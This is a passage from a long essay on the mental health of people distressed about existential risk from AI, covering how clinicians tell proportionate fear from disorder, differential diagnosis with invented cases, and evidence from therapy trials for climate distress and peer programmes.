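The size of the catastrophe is no easier to use in judging whether worry is excessive. In expected deaths, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to killing 80 million for certain, about as many as died in the Second World War. By that measure, almost no amount of worry would be excessive for Martin. But a typical forty-year-old has a more than 1% chance of dying of something else in the next ten years, and few people think this justifies hours of worry every day. The first calculation suits worry about the world (macro worry), and the second suits worry about oneself (micro worry).

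Even if everyone agreed on the probability, nobody would know how much worry it justified. If a 1% probability justified ten minutes of worry a day, and worry rose in proportion to probability, Joan would be justified in worrying for more than eight hours a day.

### How much fear is the right amount?

Luisa Rodriguez raised this problem with Spencer Greenberg in the 80,000 Hours episode about the strain of working on existential risks. She said that she worries too much about plenty of everyday things, but that these risks probably deserve more worry than people give them. She asked him how much anxiety would be right if our worry were proportionate to the size of the problem.

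Greenberg replied, without naming an amount, that being on high alert helps only in short bursts. He compared it to training for the Olympics, where even an athlete who cares only about winning rests, because constant strain would make her perform worse. He also pointed out that people have faced terrible dangers before. His grandfather had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world, and went to fight them.

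At another point, Rodriguez said she was still drawn to the idea that constant fear was correct, because it was "proportionate to the truth". Shortly afterward, Greenberg asked her to imagine a "magic dial" that could set her level of fear, an idea he took from the psychiatrist David Burns. She said she would turn it way down, though not to zero. She seems to have thought both that her fear might fit the danger and that she had far too much of it.

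These two thoughts are compatible, because an emotion can fit the facts without doing any good. A father's grief for his dead child fits the loss even if it helps nobody. So Greenberg's argument is a good reason not to spend all day afraid, but it doesn't show that constant fear exaggerates the danger, or that a person who feels it is ill. It does suggest asking whether the fear comes and goes and whether it helps the person do anything, which a clinician can find out without estimating any risk.

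### Tests that don't depend on the odds

The other criteria for GAD concern the worry and its effects, so a clinician can apply them without an opinion about AI.

One question is whether the worry has spread to several matters. This is harder to judge with AI than with most fears, because AI could affect almost everything. A woman might worry that AI will wipe out her savings, end her career and kill her son while he is young. Those could count as three worries or as one. It helps to ask about matters that have little to do with AI, such as a noise in the car or a tactless remark at a party. Martin would worry about his heart even in a week when he read nothing about AI.

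Whether a person can control the worry is probably the most useful test. Ruscio and colleagues, who want to drop the requirement that worry be "excessive", note that people with excessive worry usually also find it hard to control, and that lack of control is the more informative of the two. A person can judge her control from experience, such as whether she can put the thought aside while she reads her daughter a story, or stop reading about AI when she decides to. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* (Stewart, Chapman and Davis, 2023) also treats loss of control as one sign that worry about the climate has become a problem.

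How long a worry lasts is a weaker sign of disorder when the worry is about AI than when it is about most other things. Worry about a court case ends when the case does, so someone who is still worrying six months later is unusual. The danger from AI may last for decades, and a healthy person could think about it every week for years. Worry on most days for six months, along with symptoms such as tense muscles and poor concentration, is a stronger sign of disorder.

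Impairment is hard to judge because people's beliefs about AI can change their lives without making them ill. Ivanov's client Alex may have quit his anti-ageing job because he had weighed up the arguments about AI, or because he could not concentrate or get out of bed. Only the second would be functional impairment. A clinician has to ask what the person stopped doing and why.

Psychiatrists are starting to apply such tests to anxiety about AI. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) divides this anxiety into five kinds, including fear for human survival. Jo recommends that clinicians check for suicidal thoughts and ask whether the patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat, whether the patient is avoiding work or other people, and whether sleep or performance has suffered. The problem described above affects only the check on proportion. Jo based these recommendations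 on a literature review, and nobody has yet tested them on patients who fear extinction.

Some cases are hard to classify even with good criteria. The other main manual, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), has a guide for clinicians with a section on the "boundary with normality" for each main disorder, according to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*. In a field study, *Anxiety and Fear-Related Disorders in the ICD-11*, clinicians around the world diagnosed standard written cases. They diagnosed GAD more accurately with the new guidelines than with the old ones, but still had difficulty telling disorder from normality when the anxiety fell just below the threshold. Many people distressed about existential risk are presumably in that range.

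### Telling it apart from other conditions

Depression may be a more common diagnosis than GAD, the obvious one to consider, among people who bring such fears to a therapist. For *Climate change-related concerns in psychotherapy*, Trost, Ertl and colleagues (2024) surveyed 573 psychotherapists in Germany, of whom 410 had treated patients with concerns about climate change. Asked for these patients' main diagnoses, 53% of the therapists who answered named depression, 12% adjustment disorder and 11% GAD.

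Those are percentages of therapists, so they don't show how many patients had each diagnosis. Depression is also common among therapy patients in general, and most of the 410 therapists didn't report any patient who had come specifically because of the climate. The survey still gives clinicians good reason to look beyond GAD when someone says they are anxious about AI.

| Condition | Defining feature | A question that helps to separate it |
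|---|---|---|
| GAD | Hard-to-control worry about several matters | Do you worry as much about things unrelated to the catastrophe? |
| Major depression | Low mood or loss of interest for at least two weeks, with other symptoms | Can you still enjoy a good meal or an evening with friends? |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | Unwanted, intrusive thoughts, or rituals to relieve anxiety, or both | Do you have to repeat something until it feels safe to stop? |
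| Adjustment disorder | Trouble adapting to an identifiable source of stress | What happened just before this started? |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Reliving a traumatic event and avoiding reminders of it | Are you reliving something that has already happened? |
| Death anxiety (not a diagnosis) | Fear of one's own death | Would it comfort you to know that humanity would outlive you? |
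| Delusional or psychotic illness | A fixed belief that evidence doesn't change, sometimes with hallucinations | How do you know, and what would change your mind? |
| Burnout (not a medical condition in ICD-11) | Exhaustion, detachment and poor performance caused by stress at work | Do you recover when you are away from work? |

**Depression.** The manuals require at least five symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. ICD-11 counts hopelessness about the future as a symptom, which is hard to interpret when someone has become pessimistic by reading arguments about AI. The hopelessness is more likely to indicate depression if it extends to everyday life. A person who expects the world to end in 2035 can still look forward to the weekend, but someone with depression often can't. They may also feel worthless, which doesn't follow from any forecast about AI.

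Greenberg compares depression to being trapped in a cave with enough food and water to survive but nothing worth doing, though he acknowledges that not everyone shares this model. In this model, a belief in doom could lead to depression if the person concludes that nothing they do has any value. But depression can also come first and make the belief in doom more convincing.

**OCD.** Someone who reads the same forecasts every night may be worrying or may have a compulsion. *Visuospatial working memory capacity moderates the relationship between anxiety and OCD* summarises a theory of checking in which a person with OCD senses possible harm, becomes anxious, and checks to get relief. People without OCD also check things when they are anxious, but in OCD the thoughts or rituals are time-consuming (typically more than an hour a day) or cause serious distress or impairment. The rituals often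 have rules too, such as restarting an article if a worrying thought interrupts it.

The graduate who spent "every free second" looking for forecasts about AI might be doing this, or might just be frightened and looking for information. The post alone doesn't show which, but it would help to know whether the graduate stops searching after finding a reassuring forecast or starts again ten minutes later.

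Clinicians also use "existential OCD" for endless, unwanted questions about whether anything is real or has a purpose. A person can have those obsessions without fearing human extinction, but obsessions can also be about global threats. *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health* describes a study in which 28% of patients with OCD had obsessions or compulsions related to climate change. The review found only three studies of psychiatric patients, so that percentage may not apply to people with OCD elsewhere, let alone to fears about AI.

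**Adjustment disorder** is a diagnosis for people who have trouble adapting after a stressful event, such as losing a job or falling ill. *Adjustment Disorder* (O'Donnell, Agathos and colleagues, 2019) compares the definitions in DSM-5 and ICD-11. In DSM-5, symptoms must start within three months of the event, and the person must have either distress out of proportion to the event or impairment. In ICD-11, symptoms must start within one month, and the person must be preoccupied with the stressor and significantly impaired. Neither manual allows the diagnosis if another disorder explains the symptoms.

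The woman who lies awake most nights thinking about AI comes closer to this diagnosis than to GAD, because she has one dominant worry and sleeps poorly. She probably doesn't qualify under ICD-11, since she still does her job about as well as before. Her distress might be enough under DSM-5, but only if it is out of proportion to the danger from AI, which the clinician would again have to estimate.

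It is also unclear whether a forecast counts as a stressor. Neither manual limits what a stressor can be, so learning about the risk from AI might count, particularly if the woman's trouble began soon after she read a frightening book about it. But that stressor would have no obvious end date. According to *ICD-11 Adjustment Disorder among Organ Transplant Patients and Their Relatives*, clinicians assume that the disorder clears up within two years even if the stressor continues. Someone who has been preoccupied with AI for five years probably needs a different diagnosis, or none.

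**PTSD.** Reading about a future catastrophe doesn't satisfy the criteria for PTSD. DSM-5 requires exposure to an event such as actual or threatened death, and it excludes exposure through the news unless that is part of the person's job. People who work on existential risks can still have PTSD for other reasons. For example, a doctor who now works on preventing pandemics may have flashbacks to watching dozens of patients die of COVID-19, which a therapist could miss by asking only about the doctor's fears of the next virus.

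**Death anxiety.** Fear of dying isn't a diagnosis in either manual, though it can be part of several disorders. Someone who mainly fears their own death would take little comfort from learning that humanity will survive for a million years after they die, whereas someone distressed about existential risk should be greatly relieved. Many people have both fears and may not know which is stronger until someone asks.

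**Delusional or psychotic illness.** The belief that AI may kill everyone isn't a delusion in itself. Some leading researchers hold it and give reasons for it, and many would revise it if the evidence changed. Psychiatrists also don't usually call a belief delusional if it is common in the person's culture or subculture. Jo recommends checking whether fears about AI surveillance, manipulation or control have valid grounds or have become fixed and unrealistic. It would be far more worrying if a man said that a chatbot had chosen him to prevent the catastrophe and was sending him instructions through traffic lights.

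A true belief can be part of a psychosis too. Psychiatrists have long known that a man whose wife is unfaithful can still have delusional jealousy, if he is certain of her infidelity for reasons unrelated to her behaviour. Likewise, the man with the traffic lights would still be ill if AI turned out to be as dangerous as he feared.

**Burnout.** ICD-11 classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. It has three parts: exhaustion, growing distance from or cynicism about one's job, and feeling less effective at it. Under that definition, someone worn out from following AI news in the evenings doesn't have burnout. The 59% of Greenberg's respondents who reported burnout may have used the word more loosely, since Greenberg said it could mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function.

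Time off can help distinguish burnout from an anxiety disorder, because people with GAD keep worrying on holiday. This doesn't always work, because some AI safety researchers without GAD spend their holidays reading about new models and keep worrying too.

### Three invented cases

The three people below are invented. The details of each case suggest a conclusion, but a clinician would need an interview to confirm it.

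Hana, who is 31, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30%. She has been exhausted for six months. She has stopped caring whether anyone reads her reports, and she makes mistakes she would once have caught. On a two-week walking holiday she slept well, enjoyed herself, and talked sadly about AI on one evening. She was exhausted again within days of returning to work.

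Hana is distressed about existential risk, but on these facts she has burnout and no mental disorder. On holiday she still believed the 30% figure, yet she felt reasonably well. A clinician should still ask about depression, because it can also make people tired and detached. If she had felt just as empty on holiday, depression would be much more likely.

Tomasz, a 29-year-old electrician, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years at 2%. A picture of his parents burning comes into his head dozens of times a day. He then has to check three news sites in the same order. If somebody interrupts him, he starts again. This takes about three hours a day, and his employer has warned him about it. He knows that checking can't stop a missile. He rarely worries about anything else.

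Tomasz probably has OCD. The picture is intrusive and unwanted, and he performs a ritual with rules to get relief. This diagnosis doesn't depend on whether 2% is a sensible estimate, because checking the sites in the right order would be no more useful if the true figure were 20%. He doesn't fit GAD well, because he has one fear and spends most of the time on a ritual.

Ruth is 58 and recently retired from teaching. She thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035. For seven weeks she has felt low nearly every day. She has given up gardening and seeing friends, wakes at four, has lost weight, and can't follow the plot of a novel. She keeps thinking she was a bad mother. Some nights she thinks she would be better off dead. Her daughter suggests seeing a doctor, but Ruth says anybody who understood AI would feel the same.

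Ruth probably has major depression, and because she is thinking about suicide she needs help immediately. Her argument is mistaken even if her estimate is right. Joan, who puts the chance at 50%, understands much the same danger and still enjoys her work. Nothing about AI makes Ruth a bad mother. The belief may have helped start the depression, or retirement may have, or she may have found the gloomiest forecasts convincing because she was already depressed. Her doctor can start helping her without knowing which of these happened.

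### Whether to treat a reasonable fear as an illness

Some researchers object to using medical language for fears about real threats. Acquadro Maran, Innocenti and Begotti (2026), in *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, prefer "climate change worry" to "eco-anxiety". They argue that "anxiety" suggests an illness that needs diagnosis and treatment, and that using the word for ordinary concern could trivialise the illness.

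A label can also discredit the person who gets it. Some climate sceptics have already called people who worry about global warming neurotic. If an AI researcher with a diagnosis of GAD warned that a new model was unsafe, the company could suggest that the warning was a symptom. Treating fear as an illness can also shift attention from the cause of the fear to the person who feels it. An employer would be making this mistake if it offered staff meditation classes but ignored their reports about a dangerous product.

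The opposite risk is that doctors leave a treatable illness untreated because the patient has something real to worry about. The best evidence for this comes from surveys by Ruscio and colleagues. People who met every criterion for GAD except "excessive" worry were about six times as likely as people without GAD to later have suicidal thoughts, and 43% had sought treatment for their symptoms. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that clinicians shouldn't dismiss symptoms just because they are consistent with a person's circumstances. People had to remember the order of events, sometimes over decades, and their most common worry was money. Still, it is hard to see why the same symptoms would be harmless in someone who worried about extinction and several other things.

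A diagnosis can also decide who gets help. Ruscio and colleagues point out that people who meet the threshold may be eligible for health care or disability income that others can't get. A doctor who withholds a diagnosis because the patient's fear is reasonable may therefore be denying them treatment. Milder diagnoses matter too. In a study of trauma survivors that O'Donnell and colleagues describe, people with adjustment disorder three months after the event were 2.67 times as likely as those with no disorder to have a more severe disorder at twelve months. Most people distressed about AI haven't been through a trauma, so their risk may well be lower.

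Psychiatrists have had a similar argument about depression. Clinicians can diagnose major depression from the severity and duration of the symptoms, without showing that the patient's sadness is excessive. Critics say that this turns some normal sadness into a disorder, and dropping "excessive" from the criteria for GAD would invite the same complaint. Ruscio and colleagues accept that it is unresolved whether proportionate but disabling reactions are disorders, but they see no reason to answer that question differently for anxiety than for depression.

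One well-known proposal would settle such cases by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. On this view, a person has a disorder only if something in their mind fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure harms them. Orrù and Mannarini (2024) mention this proposal in connection with eco-anxiety in *Psychological impact of climate change emergency*. Constant fear of AI clearly can do harm, but it is much less clear whether anything has failed. If fear evolved to prepare people for short bursts of action, as Greenberg suggests, then fear that lasts for years looks like a failure. But the fear response may be working as it should by staying on for as long as the danger lasts. It evolved among people whose dangers were usually nearby and soon over, and a threat that lasts for decades may be unlike anything it evolved to handle.

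Much of the dispute goes away once we separate two proposals. One is to create a new disorder for people who fear AI or climate change. Hardly anybody in this literature wants that. Jo advises against making AI anxiety a diagnosis, and *Eco-anxiety as a public health imperative* notes that neither manual recognises eco-anxiety as one. The other is to diagnose an existing disorder, such as GAD, in someone who has it and whose worries include AI. This doesn't require calling the fear of AI irrational. Martin's doctor can diagnose GAD and also agree with him that the companies are taking too many risks.

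Some people need help without having a disorder. Orrù and Mannarini describe eco-anxiety as an understandable response to a serious crisis, but accept that it is sometimes strong enough to need professional support. The same seems true of distress about AI. This view is less helpful where patients need a diagnosis before anyone will pay for their treatment.

Changing the word to "worry" won't make people feel better, either. In their survey of 302 young Italians, Acquadro Maran and colleagues found that those more involved in environmental activism worried more about the climate and had somewhat lower well-being (14.7 against 16.4 on a scale from 0 to 25), though the survey doesn't establish why.

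Doctors already treat people whose worst fears are realistic. According to O'Donnell and colleagues, a meta-analysis of patients in cancer care found adjustment disorder in 15–19%, about as many as had major depression. These patients were right that cancer could kill them, but most had neither condition. Forecasts about AI are less certain than a cancer patient's test results, and experts dispute them. But Ruth shouldn't have to wait for experts to agree before she gets treatment, just as a doctor wouldn't make a cancer patient wait for better scans before treating their depression.

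## Does it need different treatment from clinical anxiety?

Distress about existential risk probably needs much the same treatment as clinical anxiety, with one important exception. Therapists often help anxious people by showing them that what they fear is unlikely, but this tends to fail with someone who has studied the evidence on AI and still thinks the danger is high. Most other standard methods work the same way however large the danger is. There seem to be no controlled trials of therapy for fear of extinction from AI, so the best evidence comes from a few small trials on climate distress.

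The most common talking treatment for anxiety is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which is meant to change the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. A CBT therapist treating worry often helps the client weigh the evidence for the feared outcome, face things they have been avoiding (exposure), and cut down on checking and asking for reassurance.

### Weighing the evidence

In the 80,000 Hours episode, Greenberg gave the example of someone who worries because a friend hasn't texted back. The underlying thought may be that the friend no longer likes them. The therapist asks for evidence for and against this, and the client often feels better because the thought was less realistic than it seemed.

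An AI safety researcher who has spent three years reading about the risk has probably weighed the evidence more carefully than her therapist has. If she starts the exercise thinking there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, she will probably still think so at the end. Greenberg said the technique is "really unhelpful" for people like her.

Seeking reassurance can backfire, even for a CBT therapist. In *My climate journey* (Willsher and Freeston, 2024), Willsher, who practises in the UK, describes becoming alarmed by climate protests in 2019. She read a report by the UN's climate panel, hoping to find that the protesters were catastrophising. It frightened her more, so she looked for other evidence to calm herself, and that frightened her too. Someone looking for reassurance about AI would find plenty, because experts disagree so widely, but they would soon find another alarming forecast as well.

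Therapists shouldn't abandon this step altogether. Greenberg was talking about people who had already thought hard about the risk. Someone who got scared last week by a single video may not know that many AI researchers are much less worried.

Well-informed people also have thoughts that don't follow from their forecast, such as "I'm a bad person if I take Sunday off" or "I couldn't cope". A therapist can question these without discussing AI. They can also question hopelessness, since Greenberg thinks anyone certain of doom is overconfident. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) recommends challenging negative thoughts as one response to AI anxiety, which is reasonable as long as the therapist picks the right thoughts.

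In an advice column for Grist, a therapist who signs as Leslie describes changing approach after learning more about climate change. Leslie used to help clients see what was realistic, but now wants those with climate distress to spend less time on "How bad is it?" and more on "Given what I understand, what can I do?" This change seems good for distress about AI too. But Leslie goes too far in writing that the anxiety of climate-aware clients "isn't distorted at all", because a person can be right that a danger is real and still exaggerate it. According to the same column, people react several times more strongly to threats than to good news, which can distort their view.

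### Exposure and checking

Exposure therapy often works by teaching people that what they fear is safe, but people can't learn that AI is safe by reading about it every night. Greenberg warned that people may mistake this reading for exposure and expect it to toughen them up, when it keeps the anxiety going.

Exposure can still teach people that they can stand the fear. Hannah Boettcher, a clinical psychologist who mostly treats people trying to do good with their careers, explains this in the interview *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023). Therapists used to judge exposure by how far a client's distress fell with practice. Boettcher cares more about willingness, the client's ability to feel uncomfortable and still choose freely what to do. People who distract themselves from a painful feeling get quick relief, so they keep doing it and never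 learn that the feeling would have faded by itself.

Boettcher's reasoning about Rodriguez's fear of showing colleagues unpolished work also applies to distress about AI. A father who can't play with his daughter without imagining her death could let the thought come, notice how frightened he is, and carry on with the game. That would be useful practice whether the risk from AI was 1% or 50%. He wouldn't need to read extinction scenarios at bedtime, because Boettcher doesn't recommend exposure for its own sake.

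Limits on checking the news don't depend on the size of the risk either. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He suggested that people who work on AI choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest, because a reliable way of hearing important news lets them stop worrying about missing it. He also advised replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, so a researcher who scrolls to rest might go for a walk instead of doing more work.

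Freeston, who wrote a commentary on Willsher's story, cites a survey of 1,338 British adults in which seeking information about the climate was the strongest predictor of climate anxiety. Anxiety may lead people to seek more information, so this doesn't prove that cutting down would help.

For recurring worries, Boettcher recommends scheduling "worry time", when the person works on the problem or plans something they can do about it. If they can't do anything, they can be kind to themselves or talk to somebody. Someone who starts thinking about AI at a concert, where they can't do anything about it, can tell themselves they will think about it tomorrow and go back to the music. The woman who lies awake over AI could try setting aside half an hour after dinner.

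### Acceptance, values and grief

Boettcher often uses acceptance and commitment therapy. Clients learn to notice painful thoughts without fighting them, and to act on their values even when their feelings push them to do something else. This suits people who fear AI, because they don't have to decide that the fear is false.

Greenberg compared "acceptance," which can sound like giving up, to the attitude of a patient who will probably die within a year but might survive with the right treatment. The patient can accept that death is likely and still do everything possible to prevent it. A patient in denial might skip the treatment and would have to keep pushing the thought of death away.

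Greenberg also argued that how people feel depends on what they compare their situation with. Someone left with $7,000 after losing $3,000 to a scam is miserable, while someone who had $4,000 and received $3,000 is delighted. He suggested that people may suffer less if they adjust their expectations sooner. That makes sense for a loss that has already happened, but extinction may never happen. Accepting that a catastrophe is possible is safer than treating it as certain, because a person who fully adjusted to dying in 2035 might stop looking after their health.

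The emphasis on values comes from Boettcher's view that dread points to something a person cares about. Someone who dreads AI because she hopes to have children could campaign for regulation or spend more weekends with her nieces. Boettcher thinks some dread is useful because it gives people energy and shows them what matters, but it stops being useful when they are constantly tense or only ruminating. Leslie makes a similar distinction and suggests a walk or a breathing exercise when someone keeps running through worst cases without getting anywhere.

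Grieving may help people who have dealt with the problem only by thinking about it. Willsher suspects that she threw herself into climate science partly to avoid her grief. Boettcher often sees clever people, including therapists, treat understanding a problem as most of the work when it is "approximately none" of it. A researcher could easily spend a whole session explaining a 30% estimate without mentioning that they feel sad.

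*Therapy groups for eco-distress are spreading globally to help people cope*, from EHN, describes the Good Grief Network, which runs a ten-step peer programme for people distressed about the climate. In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected dozens of essays on coping for people worried about AI. They suggest that some readers may need to grieve, others to be kinder to themselves, and others to turn terror into motivation. They are probably right, but nobody has tested which advice suits whom. They also warn that these conversations can make existing mental health conditions worse, and that their list is no substitute for professional help.

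### Does working on the problem help?

Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem. Rodriguez found this pattern striking and said that doing even something small seemed more bearable than passive dread.

Greenberg related it to behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression. Depressed people stop doing things they enjoy, which makes them feel worse, so they do even less. In behavioural activation, they plan such activities, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and rate afterwards how much they did. They usually enjoy them more than they predicted. They don't first have to settle whether life has meaning.

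The respondents' accounts don't prove that the work reduced their anxiety. People may well decide to change careers when they are unusually frightened, and extreme fear tends to ease with time whatever they do. A new job also brings a salary, a routine and colleagues who share the concern, any of which could help. And the survey probably missed anyone who tried the work, felt worse and left.

Action can also make the distress worse. Willsher at first tried to make up for other people's inaction on the climate, and the more she learned, the more she felt she had to fix. She improved after stepping back, having therapy, and joining a group of psychologists who shared her concern. She remained an activist but no longer felt responsible for everything. Freeston cites a review in which problem-focused action, managing emotions and social connection helped with the widest range of outcomes, though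 the evidence was weak overall.

An AI safety fellowship could test how the work affects anxiety by choosing among equally qualified applicants by lottery and measuring everyone's anxiety a year later. The results would also show how the unsuccessful applicants were doing. "Go and work on it" is poor advice for someone like Ezra, the graduate rejected by every AI safety organisation, although he could still volunteer or write to a politician.

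### Does the therapist have to understand AI?

On an online forum, Whestler described two therapy sessions about AI doom that produced "nothing but blank looks". The problem may have been partly the therapist, whom Whestler found harder to talk to than a stranger at a party and had chosen because the preferred therapists had no appointments.

Someone replied that some people think doom is likely but have no anxiety or depression, so beliefs must cause emotions less than we tend to assume. On this view, a therapist can teach better habits of thought without knowing much about AI. Whestler partly agreed, having felt better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI, even though the belief hadn't changed.

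Believing in doom isn't enough to make someone ill, but it can still be part of the cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. A therapist who knows nothing about the belief may also struggle to tell a reasonable fear from an exaggerated one.

The stronger reason for a therapist to know something about AI is that clients need to feel understood, and it is hard to trust a therapist who looks baffled. According to Boettcher, the average effect of therapy compared with no treatment is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average treated person does better than about 79% of untreated people. The type of therapy makes little difference to this. The relationship matters more, including whether the client finds the therapist empathetic and trustworthy and expects the therapy to work. Improvement may itself explain part of this link, since clients who are getting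 better probably like their therapists more.

Clients with climate distress seem to want the same thing. Freeston cites interviews with ten people in Sweden who had sought help for it. They valued having a therapist who understood what they were talking about. *'There's no helpline'*, a small English study, found that counsellors can help young people by bringing out and validating their feelings about the climate, but need training to do it well.

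A therapist probably needs to know enough about AI to take the fear seriously, but doesn't need their own forecast of what AI will do. A client would have much less to explain to a therapist from the AI safety community, but a therapist who is just as frightened might mistake the client's depression for a natural reaction to the news.

Boettcher said in 2023 that many of her clients thought an existential catastrophe in their lifetimes was a real possibility, but that this wasn't often the main reason they came to her.

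### Trials of treatment for climate distress

In the most relevant trial, from Sweden, Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 adults with climate distress to eight weeks of CBT over the internet or a waiting list, with 30 in each group. The programme, ClimateCope, had 15 modules. Everyone who took it got an introduction and a conclusion, plus modules chosen to fit their symptoms and wishes. Supervised psychology students sent weekly feedback. The material deliberately didn't question how serious climate change is.

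The table gives the difference between the groups after treatment in standard deviations. About 0.8 counts as large.

| Outcome | Advantage of the treated group |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 |
| Climate distress | 0.79 |
| Quality of life | 0.79 |
| Stress | 0.76 |
| Anxiety, insomnia, alcohol use | No significant difference |

These are good results for eight weeks of online help, and they suggest that therapists can reduce distress without disputing the threat. But the trial was so small that the true effect on depression could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4. Oddly, the treatment had no clear effect on anxiety, even though the distress it treats is often called climate anxiety. It may still have had a moderate effect, since a trial this size would fail to detect one about half the time.

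The treated group did about as much for the environment as the people on the waiting list. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that feeling calmer about AI risk would make them stop working on it.

*Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nine participants a year after the treatment. Many felt much the same about climate change as before but handled the feelings better. One had replaced "doomsday panic" with "sober concern". Another had realised that feeling worse didn't help the climate. The nine had volunteered, so unhappy participants may have chosen not to take part. The interviewer had helped to create the programme and had been one of its therapists, so those who did take part may have held back criticism.

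The trial can't show whether climate distress needs a special treatment, because the comparison group got no treatment at all. Ordinary online CBT might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ordinary CBT or the adapted version. Distress about AI would need the same kind of trial.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* reports that art and philosophy sessions neither reduced nor increased eco-anxiety in a pilot with primary school children. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) involved 86 girls aged 15 or 16 at one school. Those assigned to weekly climate messages and a field trip became more eco-anxious, but also more able and motivated to act. Education about a threat may therefore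 be worthwhile even if it doesn't treat distress. A larger trial is planned for CliMACT, which combines a phone app with three face-to-face sessions for young people. According to *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion in youth*, earlier work showed that the programme was feasible, but no trial has yet been large enough to show whether it works.

### Peer groups for effective altruists

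The closest thing to outcome data for people who work on existential risks comes from Rethink Wellbeing, which runs online programmes for effective altruists and similar people. In its CBT Lab, participants learn CBT methods from a workbook, practise them at home and meet in guided groups once a week for eight weeks, with later follow-ups. Topics include perfectionism, procrastination and existential dread. Some AI Safety Institute staff joined its programmes in 2024.

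All the results come from the provider. *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (Rethink Wellbeing, 2024), a post that also asks for donations, reports that well-being rose by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10 over 12 weeks. It also claims a productivity gain worth eight hours a week. Only 2.7 of those were extra hours of work, and the rest came from participants' estimates of how much more productive they had become. Rethink Wellbeing had reported a gain of about nine hours for the previous year's 42 participants.

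Of the 59 people who started the 2024 programme, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the 12-week survey, so the results cover 48. If those 11 had gained nothing, the average gain in well-being would still have been about 0.8 points. The lack of an untreated group is a bigger problem. People tend to join such a programme when they are having a bad time, and many would have felt better three months later without it. Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024), the study's registration, doesn't solve this, because it only compares versions of the programme, and participants chose their own version.

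The groups are probably useful for people who are struggling but still functioning. The registration excludes people in acute crisis.

### When ordinary treatment is needed

A person with an anxiety disorder or depression needs treatment for it, whatever they worry about. Martin, the invented patient with GAD, could weigh the evidence for his worries about his heart and his daughter's exams in the usual way. For his worry about AI, his therapist could skip the argument about probability and use scheduled worry time and limits on how much he reads about it.

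Tomasz, who checks three news sites in a fixed order to relieve his fear of nuclear war, needs the usual treatment for OCD. He would let the picture of his parents come into his mind and practise not checking.

Once Ruth has had urgent help for her suicidal thoughts, treatment for her depression might include going back to her garden and her friends before she feels like it. Her doctor might also suggest an antidepressant.

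Medication was the most disputed advice in the replies to Whestler. One person recommended SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, and said that trying them "doesn't hurt". Another thought this was too hasty given how little anyone knew about Whestler's condition. The second person was right, because SSRIs can have side effects and take weeks to work, so the decision needs a doctor. But doctors prescribe them for both GAD and depression, and a fear of AI is no reason to refuse them. Of the things they had tried, Greenberg's respondents most often singled out therapy, medication and talking to friends and family as helpful.

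Those respondents also advised newcomers not to wait for a crisis before seeking help. Someone who has started sleeping badly or waking up stressed every day can see a therapist before the problem becomes a disorder.
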